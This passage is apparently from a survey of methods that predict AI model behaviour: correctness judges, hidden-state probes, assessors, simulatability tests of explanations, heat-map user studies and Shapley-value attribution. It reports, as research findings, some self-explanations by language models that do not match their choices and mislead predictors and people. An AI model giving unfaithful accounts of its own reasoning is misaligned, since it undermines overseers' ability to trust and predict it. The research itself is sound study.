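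A judge can also use historical data without having its weights trained. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, without further training, the five most similar questions from a base model's record, with their marks, and asked it to write down its confidence as a percentage. (Models that describe another model's activations can also write down their confidence in this way.) For Gemma3-27B's answers, the examples raised AUROC from .725 to .796 and lowered ECE from .166 to .119. The same examples did not help Qwen3-8B. The method took about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with an eighth of a second for the GCM.

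For an operator, the most useful result is the coverage at a fixed risk. Llama3-70B gets about 22% of MMLU questions wrong, so accepting every answer would carry a risk well above 5%. Even with a perfect ranking, an operator could accept at most 78.3/95, or 82%, of its answers at a 5% risk. Xiao and colleagues report that the GCM allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own probabilities and 10.8% more than the single-model version. They do not say whether these gains are percentage points or relative increases. From 40% coverage, for example, a 30% gain could mean 70% or 52%.

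### The questions on which two models differ

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, object that comparisons like these can hide self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their data, pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

Suppose models A and B are either both right or both wrong on 80 out of 100 questions, and a meta-predictor knows exactly which ones B gets right but has no information about A. If it uses B's results to predict A's, it will be right 80 times. An outside model can therefore predict A's success well by estimating its own chance of answering correctly. If A has private information about its answers, and B has equally good information about B's, the two will look like equally good predictors of A.

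Ashuach and colleagues tested this with probes instead of fine-tuned judges. They gave each question to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and recorded the hidden state at the question's last token in every fifth layer. They then trained logistic regressions to predict whether one of the models, the target, would answer correctly. A self-probe used the target's hidden states, and an outside probe used those of another model. Another outside probe used a model built to represent text as vectors.

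On the full test sets, the self-probes for Llama and Qwen did no better than the best outside probe. Gemma's did slightly better on factual questions, by about .02 AUROC. But Gemma's hidden states were also particularly good at predicting the other models' results, so its advantage looks like a general strength rather than self-knowledge.

The new test scores the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. In the example above, these are the 20 questions where B's record gives the wrong prediction for A. A probe can't do well on them by relying on B's record, so any information specific to A should show in the scores.

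Ashuach and colleagues train the probes on all questions and use the disagreements only for scoring. If they also restricted training to the disagreements, A would be right exactly when B was wrong. A probe on B's hidden states could then learn to predict A's successes by detecting B's failures, again using B's correctness to predict A's, but with the relationship reversed.

On these questions, the self-probes beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The reported advantage is about 5%, but this is neither five points of accuracy nor .05 of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

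share of gap closed = (self AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

If the outside probe has an AUROC of .50 and the self-probe .525, the share is .025/.50, or 5%. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, to the comparison, the statistically significant advantages, averaged over layers, ranged from .015 to .034 AUROC. Choosing the best layer for each probe gave larger advantages, up to .081.

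The formula also gives the self-probes' scores. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, an advantage of .034 closed 6.8% of the gap, so the outside probe must have scored about .50 and the self-probe about .53. The same calculation for the other significant results puts every self-probe between roughly .48 and .60. The self-probes had a consistent advantage, but their scores on the disputed questions were close to chance.

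The test is also harder on the outside probe than ordinary use is. Anything that probe has learned about its own model's success pushes it toward the wrong prediction on every question where the models differ. A gap between the self-probe and the outside probe is still good evidence of information specific to one model, because probes that detected only a question's general difficulty would all do equally badly. But the gap does not show how much an operator would gain by switching to a self-probe. The results on the full test sets are a better guide to the gain on an ordinary mix of questions, and it was close to zero for two of the three models.

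The self-probes had no such advantage in mathematics. On disputed questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, the outside probes did as well as the self-probes. On those from GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, the outside probes usually did better, though each pair of models differed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any capable model can detect, while answering a factual question depends on whether a particular model stored the fact. Consistent with this, the advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and began to grow at about the tenth to fifteenth layer.

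Much of what the probes detect is still familiarity with a topic. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses" followed by a list, and trained self-probes on the result. These probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on TriviaQA and about the same share on MATH. But on the math word problems in GSM1K, removing the structure of the questions lowered AUROC to about .49, no better than chance.

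The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that an outsider predicts a model's mistakes about as well as the model does on an ordinary mix of questions. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little self-knowledge, but this goes further than their evidence supports because their comparisons let the outsider benefit from questions that both models answer correctly. MMLU also mixes recall with reasoning, so an advantage limited to recall would be diluted. Ashuach and colleagues show that models have some private information about their factual answers, mostly in models with seven to nine billion parameters. They also cite work in which models explained their own computations better than outside models did, but that is a different advantage from predicting errors better.

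Their probes don't take the answer as input, while the best predictor in the other study takes all of it. Neither study gives an outside judge both the answer and the base model's hidden states. Testing that combination would show whether the hidden states are worth collecting, since a judge that can recognise a wrong answer may not need information about how the base model's memory behaved.

### Moving to new questions and new models

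A meta-predictor is most useful on questions whose answers nobody has graded yet, and these questions may not resemble its training data. Xiao and colleagues tested the GCM trained on MMLU's multiple-choice questions on answers to TriviaQA questions, which offer no options and get much shorter replies.

| Predictor tested on TriviaQA | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | .827 | .839 | .155 |
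| Single-model version trained on TriviaQA | .844 | .895 | .023 |
| GCM trained on MMLU | .828 | .896 | .105 |
| The same GCM, recalibrated | .844 | .896 | .031 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the skill transfers less well to new datasets than to new models. The table supports this for calibration only. The GCM ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, but its scores no longer matched how often the answers were right.

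Fitting a smooth curve from the GCM's scores to the observed frequencies removed most of the calibration error and left the ranking unchanged. The fit used only 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 marked answers. An operator who sets the threshold from outcomes could skip the curve, but would still need some marked answers from the new dataset.

For Llama3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, training the GCM on both datasets from the start, rather than on TriviaQA alone, raised AUROC slightly from .905 to .910 but worsened ECE from .029 to .046.

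*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) examines TAC, a method that learns from marked answers how to correct an existing confidence score. When the marked answers came from a different set of questions, TAC still lowered ECE by an average of 13.88 points compared with the raw scores, but it hardly changed the ranking. Transfer worked fairly well between TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, and less well to or from PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things. Raw scores can be so badly calibrated that even a correction learned on other questions improves them, but the paper recommends using marked answers from the intended domain where they are available.

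Probes on hidden states have generalized less well to new questions than the GCM did. A linear probe scores a hidden state by how far that state lies along a particular direction. If models represented correctness the same way across datasets, a direction found on one dataset would work on the others.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) finds that a model does not know its own errors better than an outsider does. Directions learned from ARC (school science questions) and MMLU worked on each other's questions, even though the cosine between them was only .04 to .31 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, gave negative transfer. The paper infers that models represent factual correctness separately from how plausible a sentence is. Fifty labeled examples per task were enough to estimate which tasks belong together.

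How well a probe transfers to new datasets also depends on the base model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on each of three datasets and applied them unchanged to the other two. It measured how far a probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common outcome. For a Llama model, this margin was 18.9 percentage points on the original dataset and 15.2 on the others. For a Gemma model and a Qwen model, the margin on the other datasets was negative on average, so always guessing the more common outcome would have been more accurate than using the probe. Gemma's probes had larger margins than Qwen's on their original datasets but transferred the worst of the three, so performance on the original dataset was not a reliable guide to transfer.

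Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's own verdict on its answer, rather than whether the answer was right. A probe trained on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, predicted the verdicts on TriviaQA with an AUROC of .934, but one trained on TriviaQA reached only .587 on MNLI. Transfer from an old dataset to a new one is therefore weak evidence of transfer from the new one to the old.

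New versions of the base model raise a similar problem, because a meta-predictor trained on one version may be out of date for the next. The GCM handled two unfamiliar models well, but it reads text, and text from different models is fairly similar. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a companion model to estimate confidence while the base model is still learning. When a companion from one stage of training was applied to the base model from another, AUROC stayed between .869 and .893 and ECE between .092 and .119. Results were less consistent for base models trained by another method, particularly in the later stages of that training. A companion can evidently still rank answers well after an update, but an ECE of about .10 is large enough to call for recalibration.

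### Predicting before the model runs

A meta-predictor that needs only the question can run before the base model does, as MetaErr can with images, so a request can go straight to a stronger model or a person. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) calls such a predictor an assessor. It is separate from the base model, learns from test results, and estimates in advance how well the base model will do on a particular case.

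*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for these predictors. They may use the base model's activations while it reads the question but not its answer, partly so that a persuasive wrong answer cannot mislead them. The paper also cites a test in which people did only slightly better than random guessing at forecasting where GPT-4 would succeed, so human intuition is not an easy substitute for a predictor.

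The benchmark ranks pairs of a language model and a predictor. A model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless, and a strong model with erratic failures may be unsafe. The main measure is therefore the pair's coverage at a fixed risk.

For their first results, Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with each of 12 simple predictors, making 492 pairs. Each predictor used one of four standard text-processing methods to convert questions into lists of numbers, and one of three classifiers trained to predict from those numbers whether the model would answer correctly. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

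Most of these predictors were close to chance, though a few reached an AUROC of about .7. The best pairs could accept a good share of questions if the operator tolerated a 20% error rate, but this is a generous limit when the best model was already right 75% of the time. They could accept far fewer questions at a 10% limit and almost none at limits below 5%. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that the predictors had not trained on, and different pairs did best there.

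These predictors were deliberately basic and had no access to the base model's hidden states. The question-only versions of the GCM and competing methods did better on MMLU, with AUROCs of .73 to .78, but they were fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters. They too performed considerably better when also given the answer.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, changed the description of the question instead of the classifier. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating, from 0 to "5 or more", how much a question demands of something, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or attention. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Another score measures how hard the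 answer is to guess, which is low for a multiple-choice question and high for an open one.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings (numbers representing the question's words) and with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that read the question itself. The table gives average AUROC and ECE, weighted toward the more accurate base models.

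| Test questions | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | AUROC .839, ECE .011 | AUROC .840, ECE .043 | AUROC .805, ECE .032 |
| From new tasks | AUROC .810, ECE .022 | AUROC .788, ECE .075 | AUROC .740, ECE .047 |
| From new benchmarks | AUROC .747, ECE .037 | AUROC .692, ECE .121 | AUROC .480, ECE .114 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model's did, but they were better calibrated. They had an advantage on new kinds of questions, because a demand for difficult reasoning means much the same thing in any benchmark. A predictor working from the text can learn that questions in a certain style tend to be easy, which doesn't help when the style changes. The ratings also show what a failed question demanded, so a person can see why the predictor predicted a likely failure.

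The word embeddings did worse than chance on new benchmarks, possibly because of how the test works. Leaving an easy benchmark out of the training data lowers the average success rate that a predictor learns, and leaving out a hard one raises it. A predictor that learns little else will therefore predict less success on the easy benchmark than on the hard one, so its ranking will look backwards when the results are combined.

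The AUROC of .84 here is not directly comparable with the .7 in PredictaBoard, whose main test uses a single benchmark. The 20 benchmarks here range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so recognising the type of question helps a lot in predicting whether an answer is correct. Even the word embeddings scored .805 on this mixture, which suggests that the mixture explains much of the difference between the two scores.

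Predicting from ratings also takes some computation. Training the random forest takes about four seconds, but a capable language model first has to rate every new question on 18 scales. If the base model is small, answering the question and then judging the answer could take less computation.

Some assessors predict a number instead of success or failure, such as how far off a forecast of a household's energy use will be. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues asked which measure of error they should learn from, using twenty datasets in table form. Training on the measure of interest seems the natural choice, but for regression problems they often did better with a logistic error and then converted the predictions back. For an error e, it is

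2 / (1 + exp(−B|e|)) − 1, with B = ln 3 / (average size of the error)

An error of average size scores .5, one twice as large scores .8, and one ten times as large scores almost 1. With squared error, the largest of these would count a hundred times as much as the average one. Very large errors are often accidents that can't be predicted from any feature of the case, so an assessor that gives them less weight has a better chance of learning the predictable part. These experiments did not include language models.

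On new benchmarks, predictions based on the demand ratings worsened most for models trained to reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models at 84.3%, AUROC fell from .853 on familiar tasks to .710. For DeepSeek's much smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it fell from .813 to .676, the lowest result. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, it fell only from .882 to .826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. That cannot be the whole reason, since the small DeepSeek model got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

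## Testing an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model

An explanation of one answer often implies how the model will respond to other inputs, and those implications can be false. Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a predictive rule, which anyone can test by counting how often it fails.

Under their rule, a classifier reports a robin exactly when the picture shows one. Suppose the classifier sees 1,000 pictures, 100 of them of robins, and answers "yes" to 90 of the robins and 20 of the other pictures. The rule fails on 30 pictures, or 3%, which is also the classifier's error rate. Another rule might be that the classifier answers "yes" exactly when the picture contains an orange patch next to a brown one. If that rule fails on only 12 pictures, it is the more faithful explanation, even though it is a poor definition of a robin.

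An accurate rule can still be uninformative. Anyone who knows what the classifier is for learns nothing from the robin rule. Another of Fong and Vedaldi's rules is that rotating a picture leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. This will nearly always hold for a rotation of one degree, so they suggest finding the widest range of angles over which it still holds.

Explanations of single predictions are usually local rules, which cover only inputs close to the original, so a lot depends on what counts as close. Fong and Vedaldi searched for the smallest part of a picture whose removal makes the classifier's score drop sharply. For a picture of a cup, one search added fine swirls along the rim instead of hiding the cup. The swirls stopped the classifier from recognizing the cup, so the rule was true, but only for unnatural images. Fong and Vedaldi got more sensible regions by requiring them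 to be smooth and to work even when shifted by a few pixels.

### A person as the meta-predictor

People can use a rule to predict a model only if they can work it out from the explanation. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's weights would predict every output, but nobody could apply it. They therefore tested whether explanations taught people to predict an image classifier's outputs.

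Each participant went through three sessions. In each session's training phase, they studied five images, each with the classifier's prediction and a heat map of the parts that influenced it. In the test phase, they predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heat maps. They could look back at the training examples, so the test did not depend much on memory.

Participants had to make their test predictions without the heat maps, because the maps might give away the answer. If a method always marked the left edge of the image for "wolf" and the right edge for "husky", a participant who could see its heat maps would predict every output correctly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

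Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another. A baseline group saw the classifier's predictions but no heat maps. A control group saw heat maps that marked visually striking parts of the image regardless of the classifier, to check whether any extra picture made people pay more attention. Nobody saw the correct labels.

The score, called Utility, compares the accuracy of people trained with explanations to that of people trained without them:

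Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's output on a new image, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾ is a person who has studied K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾ is one who has studied the same examples without them. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility combines the three sessions and in practice is close to the average of their scores.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and paid them $1.40 each for five to eight minutes. After screening, they analyzed data from 242, 240 and 241 participants in three experiments, or about 30 per group. The classifier in the first experiment had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second separated two plant families by their leaves, which people cannot do from the outline alone. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, two categories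 in the ImageNet photo collection. In the husky and fox experiments, half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so a person who just named the animal would predict the classifier's answer no better than chance.

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
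| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The six methods measure influence differently. For example, Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and records the change in score, while Saliency uses the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad performed significantly better than the baseline on huskies and wolves, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on leaves. No method helped with foxes. Saliency tied for last place on huskies and wolves but for first place on leaves, so a method's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another.

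Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group's results that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Two of the experiments fit that conclusion, but in the experiment with leaves, the control group did slightly better than the baseline.

The ratio also exaggerates the difference between the first two experiments. Averaged over the sessions, the baseline group predicted 75% of outputs on leaves and 62% on huskies and wolves, so utility could not exceed 1.33 on leaves but could have reached 1.62 on huskies and wolves. Grad-CAM achieved 54% of the possible improvement on huskies and wolves, and Saliency achieved 39% on leaves. The result on foxes does not depend on which measure is used, because the baseline there was only 60%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

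On leaves, the explanations mainly made people learn faster. Saliency's lead over the baseline was 13 percentage points in the first session but only 4 in the third, because the baseline group kept improving from the predictions alone. Grad-CAM's lead on huskies and wolves was still 21 points in the third session, apparently because fifteen examples were not enough for most people to notice the background without an explanation.

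Heat-map methods that scored well on deletion, a common automatic test of faithfulness, were no more useful to people, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Deletion is the comprehensiveness test applied to pixels instead of words. It has the weaknesses described earlier, so this result does not show that faithfulness is unimportant. But a meta-predictor trained on deletion scores would not learn which heat maps help people understand a classifier.

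Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there. A heat map over a fox's ears, for example, does not show whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or color. In support of this, the heat maps were less useful when they marked similar-looking regions in both classes, as all six methods did on foxes. But there were only three tasks, so the foxes may have been difficult for some other reason. Fel, one of the experimenters, took the idea further in *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), which presents CRAFT, a method that extracts the visual concepts a network uses and estimates how much each one matters.

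### Language models as predictors

When an explanation is written in sentences, another language model can read it and do the predicting. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this to test explanations from 18 models, including several of the strongest available at the end of 2025. One of their tasks was to judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. The test has four steps:

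1. The base model reads a description, gives its answer and explains it.
2. The researchers choose a second patient from the same data who differs from the first in at most two features.
3. A predictor model sees both patients and the base model's answer about the first, and predicts its answer about the second.
4. The predictor does this again with the explanation in view.

The explanation stays visible, unlike the heat maps in the human experiment. But it concerns the answer for the first patient, which the predictor already knew, so it is less likely to reveal the answer being predicted.

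The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without. Dividing it by the largest gain possible gives the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, for an NSG of 34.7%. Explanations that made every prediction correct would score 100%, and a negative score means the predictors did better without the explanations.

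Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs, a thousand from each of seven datasets. Six contain records of people, such as patients, employees or bank customers. The seventh, Moral Machines, poses dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. They averaged the results over five predictors, which were smaller or cheaper models than the best of the time. Here are some of the results:

| Base model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG |
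|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

On average, every model's explanations helped predict its behavior. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but a small Gemma model scored highest, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Explanations helped more with near neighbors than with more distant cases, as expected of local rules.

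The gain from explanations depends on the predictor. Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, which is 34% of the possible improvement. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, which is 23%. A stronger predictor can already guess much of what an explanation contains, so scores obtained with weak predictors may overstate how much explanations help strong ones.

### Is the gain evidence of faithfulness?

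An explanation could help the predictor without reflecting what produced the answer, perhaps as a reminder of which features usually matter in heart disease. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for each family's three leading models.

| Base model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
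|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, by between about half a point and just over one point of plain accuracy, and none of the differences looks like chance. But 88% to 95% of the gain remained after the swap.

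The rest of the gain could have come from general help to the predictor. Without explanations, predictors too often expected the base model to change its answer. When the base model gave the same answer to both cases in a pair, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time, and the explanations cut this to 20.4%. Almost any sensible explanation of the first case might have produced part of that drop.

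The gain that remains after the swap could also have come from similarity between the models, so it doesn't prove that the explanations are unfaithful. If two models both judge heart disease mainly by age and chest pain, either can write an accurate explanation of the other's answer without knowing anything about the other model.

Cases where the two models disagree are more informative. In one, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude's listed a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed both her education and her time at the company, the models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer when given that model's explanation, but not when given the other model's. Mayne and colleagues picked this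 single example to illustrate the effect. Their averages also include the many pairs on which the models agree, which can hide what is specific to each model, as happened in the comparison of probes on hidden states.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage of a model's own explanations to privileged self-knowledge. Access to written reasoning can't fully explain the advantage, because it also appeared in models that did no reasoning before answering. But a model could have this advantage without observing its own processing. For example, a model that has learned that new employees often leave will tend to rely on time at the company in its answers and mention it in its explanations. Those explanations then help predict its later answers, whether or not that belief determined the answer being explained.

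In another test, the baseline predictor saw only the second question, without the base model's answer to the first. Adding the first answer and its explanation improved predictions most for Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the least helpful explanations in the main test. That model gives nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so a predictor that sees one answer can guess most of the others without any insight into how the model decides.

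A faithful explanation can also score badly. GPT-5.2 once explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the outcomes were equal. If true, that explanation is faithful, but it doesn't help predict the next choice. Some models also answer the same question differently on different runs, which limits the score. A predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most common answer to each question would have reached an NSG of only 77.8%. The measured score was 35.6%, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

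A high NSG is therefore good evidence that explanations contain useful information about a model, and weaker evidence that they describe how it reached its answers. Failures are easier to interpret. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved and killed the men again, so the stated principle did not decide these choices.

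NSG was 6.0% on these dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, so its explanations of moral choices made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues also count an explanation as "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong when given it. Such explanations made up between 5.8% and 15.1% of cases for the ten models they list. The count does not require any predictor to have been right without the explanation, so it probably includes some cases that were hard to predict anyway.

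### People gain more confidence than accuracy

Language models may not be good substitutes for people in these tests. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which is too small a gain to rule out chance.

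The volunteers' average confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Someone using the explanations to decide whether to rely on the model could therefore become surer of their predictions without predicting much better. Some explanations misled the volunteers. One volunteer correctly predicted GPT-4's answer about police work, but then read an explanation in which GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

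Language models that took the same kind of test gained far more, about 15 percentage points for a stronger one and 31 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A gain measured with language models is therefore weak evidence about whether the same explanations would help a human reviewer.

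The volunteers' accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was altered. Without explanations, they were right 82% of the time when the new version only changed a word, such as "some" to "all", but 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption behind the question. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. If the new version changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, people had to guess.

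### Predicting whether the answer is right

Someone who has learned that a classifier looks for snow can predict its outputs, including its mistakes. But a user who already has the output needs to know whether it is right. An explanation helps with that only if they also know something about the task, such as that huskies often stand in snow.

Mayne and colleagues asked the base models to rate their confidence in each answer. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when the rating was high and 4.5 points when it was low. Yet the answers were right 57.3% of the time at high confidence and 67.8% at low confidence. Only about 2% of ratings were low, but high and medium ratings did not separate right answers from wrong ones either. A rating like this could therefore help people choose which explanations to rely on, but not which answers.

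*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) used explanations for the second purpose. The base model was a version of the language model RoBERTa, trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out words from a passage. Ye and Durrett wanted to tell, without access to the model's internals, which of its answers to trust on unfamiliar data.

They began by explaining each answer with LIME. The method hides random sets of words, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model on these altered inputs. The weight of each word is its attribution. Since the words differ from one question to the next, Ye and Durrett added up the attributions by type of word:

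F(v) = Σ φᵢ, over all words i of type v

where φᵢ is the attribution of word i. One such total covers proper nouns in the question, and another covers verbs in the passage. A random forest then learned from 500 marked answers to predict whether the base model was right, using these totals together with simpler features such as the model's probabilities.

Adversarial SQuAD is a test that adds a misleading sentence to each passage. For example, if the question is "Which river flows through Prague?", the added sentence might be "The river Arno flows through Florence". A model that relies on "Prague" is less likely to be misled, but one that relies on "river flows through" may well answer "Arno". Low attribution to the question's proper nouns is therefore a sign, on this test, that the answer may be wrong.

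The next table compares four scores. Each figure is the average quality of the accepted answers over all levels of coverage, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Information used | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability only | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Several probabilities and text lengths | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| The same, plus types of word | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, plus LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

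The full meta-predictor beat the top probability by 13.0 points on adversarial SQuAD, but by only 2.0 on TriviaQA and 2.5 on HotpotQA, where many questions require several steps of reasoning. The attributions themselves contributed about 6.4 points on the adversarial questions and between 1 and 2 on the others (third row). When the system accepted only its highest-scored quarter of adversarial answers, their quality was 72.4 with the top probability and 92.3 with the attributions. The 92.3 was as good as the base model's average on ordinary SQuAD questions.

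The adversarial result is impressive, but the case is unusually favorable because all the misleading sentences work in the same way, so the mistakes produce a consistent pattern in the attributions. The stability check for image classifiers also helped most against deliberate attacks. Ye and Durrett's meta-predictor did not transfer between adversarial SQuAD and the other datasets. One trained on the adversarial questions scored 72.9 on TriviaQA, worse than using the model's top probability. Transfer between TriviaQA and HotpotQA worked better, beating the top probability by a little over a point in each direction.

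Sometimes a meta-predictor of this kind learns the task instead of the base model's weaknesses. Ye and Durrett also took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and used it to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Its accuracy was 50.5%, about chance. A meta-predictor without attributions correctly predicted whether the model was right in 74.0% of cases. Because the task has only two possible answers, knowing that one is wrong gives the other, so this meta-predictor had in effect learned the task itself. Adding attributions raised its accuracy by only one point.

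The attributions don't have to be faithful for this to work. They only have to differ between right and wrong answers, so attributions that misdescribe the model in a consistent way could be just as useful to the random forest. Each attribution also takes many runs of the base model to produce.

An operator who can retrain the base model can often make better use of the 500 marked answers by fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning raised the score on adversarial SQuAD to 92.7, mostly by improving the model's answers. On TriviaQA, however, it scored 77.6, slightly below the 78.7 achieved with attributions and no change to the model. More recent correctness predictors, such as the language models that Xiao and colleagues trained, use the answer directly, without attributions. Neither study tests whether adding attributions would improve such predictors.

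## Feature attributions: predicting which cheap explanations are inaccurate

Ye and Durrett used attributions as evidence about a model's answers. Attributions can also be wrong, and their approximation error is fairly easy to measure. Many attributions are quick approximations to a slower calculation. A researcher can run the slow calculation on a sample of inputs, compare the results with the quick version's, and train a meta-predictor on the differences.

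Most of this work concerns Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. When Shapley values are used to explain a model, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output.

### What a Shapley value costs

Imagine revealing an input's features to the model one at a time, in random order, and recording how much the output changes when feature i appears. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

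φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the features in the set S. The sum covers every set that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The invented film review from the first section contains the words "awful", "dreadful" and "overlong". "Awful" adds .4 to the probability of a negative review if it comes before "dreadful" and nothing if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of "awful" is .2. "Dreadful" also gets .2, and "overlong" gets .1 because it always adds that much. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the final output and the starting point, which here is .9 - .4 = .5.

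Three words make eight sets, so this calculation takes eight runs of the model. Each extra feature doubles the number of runs, so d features take 2^d runs. That is 4,096 runs for 12 features and almost 300 quadrillion for 58.

Sampling reduces the number of model runs. One method draws m random orders of the d features and averages over them, which takes md + 1 runs. With 12 orders, that is 145 runs for 12 features and 697 for 58. Another method, KernelSHAP, runs the model on randomly chosen sets of features and fits a weighted sum to the outputs.

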